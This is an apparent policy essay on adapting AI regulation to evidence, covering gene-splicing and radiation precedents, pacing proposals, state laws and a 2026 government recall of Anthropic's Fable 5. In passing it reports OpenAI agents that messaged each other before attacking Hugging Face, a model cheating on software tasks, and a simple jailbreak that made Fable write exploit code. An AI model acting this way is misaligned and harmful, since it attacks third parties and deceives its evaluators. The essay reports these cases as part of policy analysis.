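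People who want evidence before rules can object that process rules are also a burden and may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that the major developers have already promised to do even the most demanding things on the list. But a company's promise is easier to change than a law, and smaller developers may have promised nothing. Casper and colleagues answer the second objection by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work.

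OpenAI published its findings on the July incidents and invited investigators in, so companies do sometimes produce important evidence voluntarily. But OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, and those limits excluded the questions a regulator would most need to answer.

The reply about stricter rules is convincing only if the new information covers both the risks of AI and the benefits lost to regulation. Most of the 15 measures would collect evidence about risks. Under one, developers would report how people use released models and with what effects, which might capture some benefits, but none would record products that a rule delayed or prevented. A regulator with only this information could learn that its rules were too weak but would rarely learn that they were too strict. The regulator could also ask developers to log every launch that a rule delayed and for how long. Since developers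 have reason to exaggerate, it could check the log against launch dates in countries without the rule.

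## How can rules be written so that they change when the evidence does?

A regulator that learns a rule is too strict still has to change it. American biologists who spliced genes in the 1970s got looser safety rules within three years of the first ones, but nuclear plants followed the same radiation principle for half a century before a president ordered that it be reconsidered.

### Gene splicing, where tests came quickly

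In the early 1970s biologists learned to take DNA from one organism and grow it inside another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, issued guidelines for research on this "recombinant DNA". NIH banned a few experiments and sorted the rest by suspected danger, requiring more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for the more worrying ones.

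In 1977 about 50 specialists, many of them experts on infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA couldn't turn K-12, the usual laboratory strain, into an epidemic germ, because decades in the laboratory had left it badly suited to life in the human gut. NIH researchers also tested the risk directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice didn't catch the virus.

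An NIH advisory committee reviewed the proposed changes, and the director made the decision. Looser guidelines took effect in January 1979. A year later, NIH allowed most experiments with K-12 at the lowest level of containment.

NIH could loosen the rules quickly because they were conditions on research grants, which its director could revise without a vote in Congress. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the work but passed none. The danger was also easy to test, since a sceptic could name an experiment that would change their mind and someone could run it within months.

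The historian Susan Wright has argued that the scientists narrowed the question to epidemics, leaving out other harms, and that competition helped drive the relaxation of the rules. The researchers who wanted looser rules had an interest in getting them. But biologists have since done an enormous number of these experiments without starting an epidemic, so those researchers appear to have been right about the main fear.

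### Radiation, where no test can settle it

Radiation protection is based on the linear no-threshold model, under which harm is proportional to dose, so even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk. It also follows the ALARA principle, which requires plants and hospitals to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit.

Scientists agree that high doses of radiation cause cancer but disagree about low ones. Defenders of the linear model point to studies such as INWORKS, which followed about 310,000 nuclear workers and found that cancer deaths rose with dose. Critics answer that cells repair small amounts of damage, so low doses may do less harm than the model predicts, or none.

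Comparing exposed and unexposed people can't show whether the model is right at the doses most people receive. Under the model, 100 millisieverts causes cancer in about one person in 100, on top of the 42 in 100 who would get it anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 38,000 people exposed to that dose and as many unexposed. At 1 millisievert, the yearly limit for the public, the extra risk is 1 in 10,000, and each group would need about 380 million people.

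The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, rejected petitions to abandon the linear model in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the model and ALARA. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC proposed dropping ALARA in July 2026 while keeping its dose limits. Plants would instead have to take set precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The NRC expected to finish its rule in the coming months and was still preparing it in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

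Critics of ALARA say it gives plants a standard that keeps changing. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that it already allows trade-offs against cost, and that the NRC should improve it. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave an example of excessive caution. A worker in full protective gear moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than a low dose of radiation.

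Higley also pointed out a problem with removing one rule at a time. American workers may receive up to 50 millisieverts a year, while the international recommendation is an average of 20. The NRC once decided that matching the lower figure wasn't worth the expense because actual doses were already below it, and ALARA had helped to keep them there. If the NRC drops ALARA, the case for leaving the limit at 50 weakens, so a regulator that loosens one rule may have to tighten another.

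### A speed limit that moves

The biologists learned partly by doing experiments and partly by taking time to study the results. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models these two ways of learning mathematically. In the model, a company learns by doing when it scales a technology up, and by waiting when time passes at the same scale. Scaling up is dangerous because nobody can scale back down, but waiting delays the benefits.

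In an invented example, a technology has a 70% chance of being beneficial and a 30% chance of being harmful. At half scale, it does society 10 units of good a year if beneficial and 10 units of harm if harmful. At full scale, it does 20 units of good or 40 units of harm a year. Society can find out which kind it is by using the technology at half scale for a year, but learns nothing from a year without using it.

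| Plan | Expected benefit, year 1 | Expected benefit, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Half scale, then full scale if beneficial | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| No use, then half scale | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Going to half scale first is best for society. But a company that keeps all the benefits and bears only a tenth of the harm expects to gain 25.6 units by going to full scale at once and 20.4 by following the gradual plan, so it goes too fast.

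Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive cap on how far a company may scale a technology. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows at the time. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. In the example, the cap is half scale in the first year and rises to full scale in the second if the news is good.

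Their first theorem covers the case where the company knows more than the regulator. It shows that no other rule in their model, including taxes that vary with time and scale, gives society a better worst case. This holds however the company might learn more, and for a broad class of preferences it might have. If the company has no extra knowledge, the regulator can't do better than steer the technology directly. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Since it takes harm less seriously than society does, any reason good enough to make it hold back is good enough for society too. In the example, a company that knew the technology was harmful would not use it at all, which would save society 20 units over the two years.

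The second theorem concerns whether a regulator would stick to its rule. A rule can look good when a government adopts it but worse once the company has acted, and a company that expects the government to back down will act on that expectation. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that keeps the first guarantee and avoids this problem. After the regulator adopts it, switching to another rule would never do at least as well in every case and better in some.

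Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is always more willing to take risks than society is. A cap does nothing for a company that moves too slowly because it fears lawsuits. They also model a single company with no foreign rival, and a regulator that can see the level of the technology and enforce the cap. Above all, the regulator has to know how valuable the benefits are, how bad the harms are and how likely each is, which is what people disagree about in the case of AI. The theorems therefore support a particular shape of rule but can't show whether a given cap is too strict. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from later models, which caused no significant harm.

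The model can also include safety research, which gives the harmful technology some chance of becoming safe over time. That chance is lower at larger scales. An adaptive limit is still the best rule, although the cap may rise more slowly.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a speed limit for AI. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements, including a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones.

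*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a proposal for a mandatory wait. After training a frontier model with significantly greater abilities, a company would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work.

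Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, the waiting period ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. The passage lets the agency lengthen the wait but doesn't mention shortening it. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed nearly the reverse on the same day. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes them as wanting limits that could evolve as confidence in safety increases and human abilities grow. These would limit how much smarter than people AI may become. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that they name no government role and no means of enforcement.

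Another part of Amodei's plan, closer to the adaptive cap, would let an agency block a model from training or deployment if its abilities passed a threshold and its safety and security had not kept up. In September he had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capability research. According to Parekh, he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer and not just for slowing down.

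The waiting period would probably delay AI only a little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, where a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström's rougher calculation is that if six generations of models separate today's from one that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate.

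Amodei says even a short wait also stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers time to study it. Whether 14 days is enough depends on how long problems take to appear. In OpenAI's case, about 60 days passed between the agents' first messages to each other and their attack on Hugging Face, so a 14-day wait would have been far too short to catch the attack, and a 60-day wait would barely have been long enough.

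Anthropic's short wait may reflect competition as much as evidence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on companies to keep up with rivals. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This suggests that the extra time was useful, although the number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

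Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, so that states can go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. This arrangement makes rules easier to tighten than to loosen. If Congress relaxed a requirement because new evidence showed it was pointless, a state could keep its own version. The public is therefore protected if federal rules are too weak, but developers are still exposed to rules that are too strict.

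### What happens if nobody acts

Legislators can build change into a law in several ways. The main difference is what happens when everyone is busy with something else.

| Device | If nobody acts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule lapses | A good rule lapses by accident, or legislators renew a bad one without looking |
| Scheduled review | The rule stays | The reviewer changes nothing, or nobody follows the advice |
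| Trigger | The rule changes when the condition is met | The condition measures the wrong thing or is too vague |
| Reserve power | Nothing changes | Officials never use the power, or use it for another purpose |

A US safety programme expired under a sunset clause in July 2023. It had required chemical plants that might attract terrorists to have security plans. Hardly anyone in Congress had concluded that the country would be better off without it, and the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote.

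A trigger needs a clear definition. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on monthly risk would also be a trigger, but assessors could argue endlessly about the number. A condition such as "the model completes this hacking test without help" is easier to check, though it may be a weaker measure of the danger.

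It also matters who can change the definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes definitions in a statute from those in an agency's regulations. If ordinary models come to exceed a size threshold like California's, a legislature has to amend a threshold written into statute, while an agency can more quickly revise one that the statute leaves to it. But a new administration can use the same freedom to make the rule ineffective.

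### Do sunsets and reviews remove bad rules?

Sunset laws, which close agencies and licensing boards on a set date unless the legislature renews them, have eliminated some agencies, but not many. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most other states soon copied it. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, which has abolished about 40 agencies outright in more than four decades and merged about 50 others.

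Occupational licences are a harder test of sunset reviews, because economists have long argued that many of them protect incumbents more than customers. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) identifies eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Licence holders have a much stronger reason to attend a sunset hearing than customers who pay slightly more for a haircut.

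Temporary restrictions can also become permanent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies' reviews of their existing rules led to changes more often when the agencies chose to do them than when the law required them. Required reviews usually ended with no change. An agency probably chooses to review a rule when it already has a complaint or new evidence. An unchanged rule may also be a good one, so these findings don't show how many bad rules survived.

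An expiry date on its own therefore does little. NIH's guidelines changed because a committee met regularly, people who wanted changes brought it evidence, and the director could act on its advice. For AI rules, developers are the most likely to bring evidence that a rule goes too far, and they have the staff to attend every hearing. Licence holders defended the rules under review in the American cases, but developers would often want AI rules removed. A sunset clause in an AI law may so be more likely to remove a rule, good or bad, than the American record suggests.

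### Preparing before the risk is clear

Winter and Bullock would rather governments prepare to oversee AI than restrict it. Their argument for "radical optionality" rests on four assumptions: AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, some government oversight of such a technology is inevitable, and building the capacity to oversee it takes years. The last assumption is the reason to act now, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month would lose little by waiting.

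They reject strict early rules because governments have usually predicted technology badly. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-term risk, since authoritarian countries would continue the research. But they concede that if powerful AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, preparation may no longer be enough, and substantive rules could be both necessary and politically inevitable.

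The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, reaches similar conclusions with more specific plans. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set five criteria for acting now. A measure should

- target only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm,
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible,
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous,
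- not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage,
- not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

One proposal is for Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year. Under the break-even formula used for the $10 billion rule, that funding would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 49 million. That effect would be too small to measure, but the cost is low enough that better knowledge alone might justify it.

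Fist and colleagues also want CAISI to write "if-then" commitments before anyone needs them. If a model reached a set level of ability or risk, the developer would have to take a set precaution. The government would consider shifting researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety, defence and the spread of existing AI once certain thresholds were passed. Fist and Khan believe that planned limits could avoid slowing overall innovation. They expect that without a plan, public pressure would produce something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

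Part of the plan addresses rivals. Governments can't rely on an agreement to limit AI unless they can check that others are keeping it, and Fist and colleagues say that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people work on the technology for checking. But they also want the United States to extend its lead over China. A reader objected that this would mean advancing frontier abilities, when the rest of the plan is meant to make it possible to slow that advance.

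The Institute for Progress wants each measure to be worthwhile even if the danger never comes. That test protects better against going too far than Winter and Bullock's almost unlimited budget, because people can check whether a measure's price is low.

### Does reserve capacity stay in reserve?

Officials can be tempted to use a dormant power. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to restrain presidents, and the act required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. For decades, Congress almost never did so. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later, and in 2025 President Trump used emergency economic powers from the 1970s to impose tariffs on most of the world.

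Governments can also lose capacity they once had. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. An AI testing body that is never needed may similarly lose its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point about a proposed US framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing.

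Fear of misuse is a good reason to separate the power to gather evidence about AI models from the power to stop them. A government can hire testers and collect incident reports now without giving an official the discretion to stop a model. It can grant that discretion in a separate law, limited to conditions stated in advance. Leaving the power out of the law doesn't guarantee restraint, since the administration that revoked Biden's AI order went on to ban a frontier model in June 2026.

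### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It kept the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which cover the most serious risks.

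In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed a more adaptive schedule. The requirements would have started six months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, or twelve months after for AI inside products, with the later dates as a backstop. The standards tell companies how to meet the law's general demands, and the bodies writing them had fallen far behind. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This gave companies certainty, but the dates won't move if the standards are early or late.

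No new evidence had shown that high-risk systems were safer than legislators had thought. But the standards were missing, and without them companies would have spent money guessing what the law required. Competitiveness also mattered, and Mario Draghi's review for the Commission had urged the EU to concentrate on closing the innovation gap with the United States and China. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules.

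The rules were delayed because of economic pressure and a lack of readiness, not because anyone had learned more about the risk. The delay may still be justified, since a rule that nobody can yet follow properly costs a lot and protects few people, and its marginal value may well be negative until the standards arrive. But the delay is not evidence that the requirements themselves go too far, and people will know no more about that in December 2027 unless someone collects the evidence before then.

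### When to loosen, hold or tighten

These cases suggest conditions that a government could write into an AI law. A regulator should loosen a requirement when

- independent researchers have tried to produce the feared harm under conditions that favour it, as NIH did with polyoma, and have failed,
- monitors still catch planted misbehaviour as often as before, so a fall in incidents is real,
- no other rule depends on the requirement, as the radiation limit for workers came to depend on ALARA,
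- the regulator could restore the requirement within months.

It should also loosen a requirement that costs more than removing the whole risk would be worth, even if none of these conditions holds.

One clear warning is enough to justify tightening the rules. Such a warning could be a model that crosses a capability threshold before its safeguards pass the matching test, an incident of a kind the rules assumed couldn't happen, or a sharp fall in the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch. The response should address the failure that occurred. A break-in through a badly isolated test would justify requiring better isolation and halting such tests until it is in place, but not banning the sale of existing models.

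In other cases the regulator should leave the rule as it is. A few years without major incidents, a developer's estimate of its own costs or a frightening film isn't enough reason to tighten or loosen it. If part of a rule relies on standards or tests that aren't ready, the regulator can postpone that part until they are ready or until a fixed final date, whichever comes first.

Since one warning is enough to tighten a rule but loosening it usually takes several findings, the rules would gradually become stricter. That bias makes sense for measures that impose little burden and guard against irreversible harm. For pacing or a ban, it could produce the permanent halt that Bostrom fears, so those measures should expire after a year or two unless legislators vote to renew them. Reporting duties can stay in force until someone shows that they are useless, because an accidental lapse would cut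 off the evidence needed to judge the other rules.

Whether a condition has been met is a technical question, so an agency with its own testers and access to developers' systems should decide it. The agency should publish its reasons within a fixed time and consult specialists who don't work for AI companies, as NIH consulted experts on infection. Elected legislators should decide how much safety is worth, because testing can't settle that. CAISI is the obvious American candidate for the technical job, but it sits in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. Its findings would be more credible if the department's political leaders couldn't edit them.

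## Had AI regulation gone too far by the end of 2026?

Little of the AI safety law in force in December 2026 seems to go too far. The most likely example is a US federal order, now withdrawn, that kept Anthropic's newest public model offline for 18 days in June. Several proposals made since then could go too far, but for most that depends on details legislators haven't settled.

### The rules in force

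California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically for frontier developers. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, three months after California's law. The two laws differed on definitions, duties and penalties, and New York amended its act in March 2026 to match California's more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois passed its law later that year. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that all three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

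In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties normally begin at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU kept these duties when it postponed its rules for high-risk applications.

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials hadn't finished the framework a month later.

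### Does a second copy of a rule help?

Critics of the state laws object partly to how many there are. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Juan Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Londono wants a single federal statute that overrides them. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* is harsher, calling state and local AI policy in general a "regulatory briar patch" of laws based on fear.

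Londono's point is a good one when applied to each additional law. If California already makes a developer publish a safety plan, a second state that demands the same plan adds paperwork but hardly any safety, so its rule can go too far even if California's was worthwhile.

But for now the duplicate state rules cost developers little. New York's amendments removed much of the conflict with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states also let developers meet some duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Suppose that ten developers each spend $5 million a year on the three laws, far more than the estimated paperwork costs of a single reporting rule. A reduction of 1 in 82 million in the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills every American would be enough to justify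 that cost. Nearly every inexpensive rule passes that test, so passing it is weak evidence that the laws do any good.

These laws may do little. Much of California's law codifies what the major companies already claim to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. That keeps the cost down but also limits the benefit, which comes mainly from making it harder for a company to drop a promise once it becomes inconvenient. Bailey still considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules.

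The definition of a frontier model could make these laws excessive later. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. Each year, more ordinary models exceed a fixed computing threshold. So far there is no good evidence that the disclosure laws demand too much. People who expect an imminent catastrophe have more reason to complain that the laws demand too little, since California still lets developers decide whether to release a model.

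### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. In the month before release, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem. It had also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

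Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

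A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which governments normally use to keep certain goods and technology out of foreign hands. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation and advised other developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

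The alarm began with researchers at Amazon, which supplies most of Anthropic's cloud computing. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. When they used it, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

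Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that developers could release almost no new frontier models if the government recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

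The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the classifier interferes more often with ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

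Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the US government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. He also reportedly wrote to the company that it had agreed to look for security risks itself and notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

### Was the restriction worth its cost?

The benefit of the restriction depends on what an attacker could have done with Fable that they couldn't have done without it. Anthropic tested this after the order. Several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable removed almost none of the danger Amazon found, because an attacker could have used another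 model. For much the same reason, California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can easily get elsewhere.

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, it is hard to see why the government needed to recall the model. But officials may have had other evidence. They may also have reasoned that if someone could get past the safeguards within three days, someone else would soon find a more dangerous jailbreak. That would have been a sensible worry about a model with such strong hacking abilities, even though this jailbreak was minor.

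The reported jailbreak doesn't explain the ban on Mythos so well, because Mythos already had fewer safeguards and only trusted organisations could use it. They used it to find flaws in computer systems before attackers did, so taking it away for two weeks may have made some of those systems less safe.

Some invented numbers illustrate how large the benefit had to be. Suppose 200 million people would have used Fable, and each lost 10 cents' worth of value a day by using an older model instead. Over 18 days they would have lost $360 million. To break even, the restriction had to reduce the probability of a $100 billion cyberattack by about 1 in 280. That is a lot to expect from blocking a technique that worked on other models. If officials feared an attack ten times as destructive, a reduction of 1 in 2,800 would have been enough.

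Anthropic also seems to have had a less disruptive option. It could have kept Fable online for most work and sent anything resembling the Amazon prompt to an older model, as it does now. A crude filter built in a day would have blocked more legitimate coding than the finished classifier, but users could still have used Fable for everything else.

The restriction probably gave the government a strong bargaining position, and the promise of earlier access to new models could be more useful than anything it gained in those 18 days. But Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to much of this even without the restriction.

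On the published evidence, the recall went too far, because it did real harm while the same danger remained available elsewhere. An outsider can't be certain without seeing the government's evidence. Amazon's report would help, as would logs showing whether anyone else had used the technique before the shutdown. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. It might score higher on effort, since the prompt was so simple.

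### Licensing without written conditions

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its new model series, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Officials were reportedly worried about cyberattacks again. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default".

A staggered release is easier to defend than a recall because nobody loses a tool they already use, and developers and officials can learn from the first users before the rest of the public gets access. It resembles the gradual plan in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed-limit model. There was also some reason for caution about GPT-5.6, since METR said that the strongest version cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

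But the speed-limit model also needs a rule for when the limit rises, and the government hadn't published one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the supposedly voluntary order of 2 June had created a licensing system in which nobody knew how to get a licence. It added that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company would have to do.

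This is the best argument that regulation had taken the wrong form. A company can build better safeguards to meet a published standard, but if it has to guess what officials want, it may spend money on the wrong precautions or hold back a model that officials would have accepted. Releases are then delayed as they would be under a licensing system, but without much of the safety benefit. The uncertainty also affects companies that never receive a letter.

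The administration has since moved towards a more regular arrangement, though still without a law. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pact with the White House that covers internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December officials and company leaders set the first deadlines for the pact, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

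Audits burden companies less than delays do, and they can cover testing and research that a check just before release would miss. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during OpenAI's own testing. But under the accord, companies hire their own auditors and break no law if they miss a deadline. The accord probably offers too little protection against catastrophe unless the government makes some of it compulsory.

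### What the employees asked for

By late July, the most prominent call for new powers came from AI company employees. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They feared that once AI does most of that research, its abilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

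The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But one early count found that only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed.

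They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who had debated against Max Tegmark's proposed ban on superintelligence and now works for OpenAI, supported that distinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Until the July break-in, Mowshowitz thought it would be premature to force companies to slow down, although he considers the danger high.

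Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

The comparison is fair about the size of the risk, but closing a bridge usually forces drivers to take a detour at most. Suppose the risk is 2%, the lowest figure Soares mentions, and a one-year delay costs Americans $900 billion. If AI would have saved no lives that year, the delay only has to remove about a ninetieth of the risk to be worthwhile. If AI would have prevented nearly every death, the delay has to remove about a third of it. Either could be true of a particular delay, and a government can't determine which from the 2% alone.

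Granting the request would be a much smaller burden than a delay. It would mostly fund research into ways of checking that companies and countries keep an agreement, a field with very few researchers. The danger, as with Bostrom's permafrost, is that a government with the tools to slow AI development will use them too readily. An OpenAI employee who signed under the name viemccoy promised to resist a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". This danger is a good reason to write the conditions for ending a slowdown before anyone starts one, but not a good reason to remain unable to slow down. Governments have done too little to develop that ability.

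### Three bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and how much control the government would have over development.

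| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards and power to block release |
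| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator may require them |

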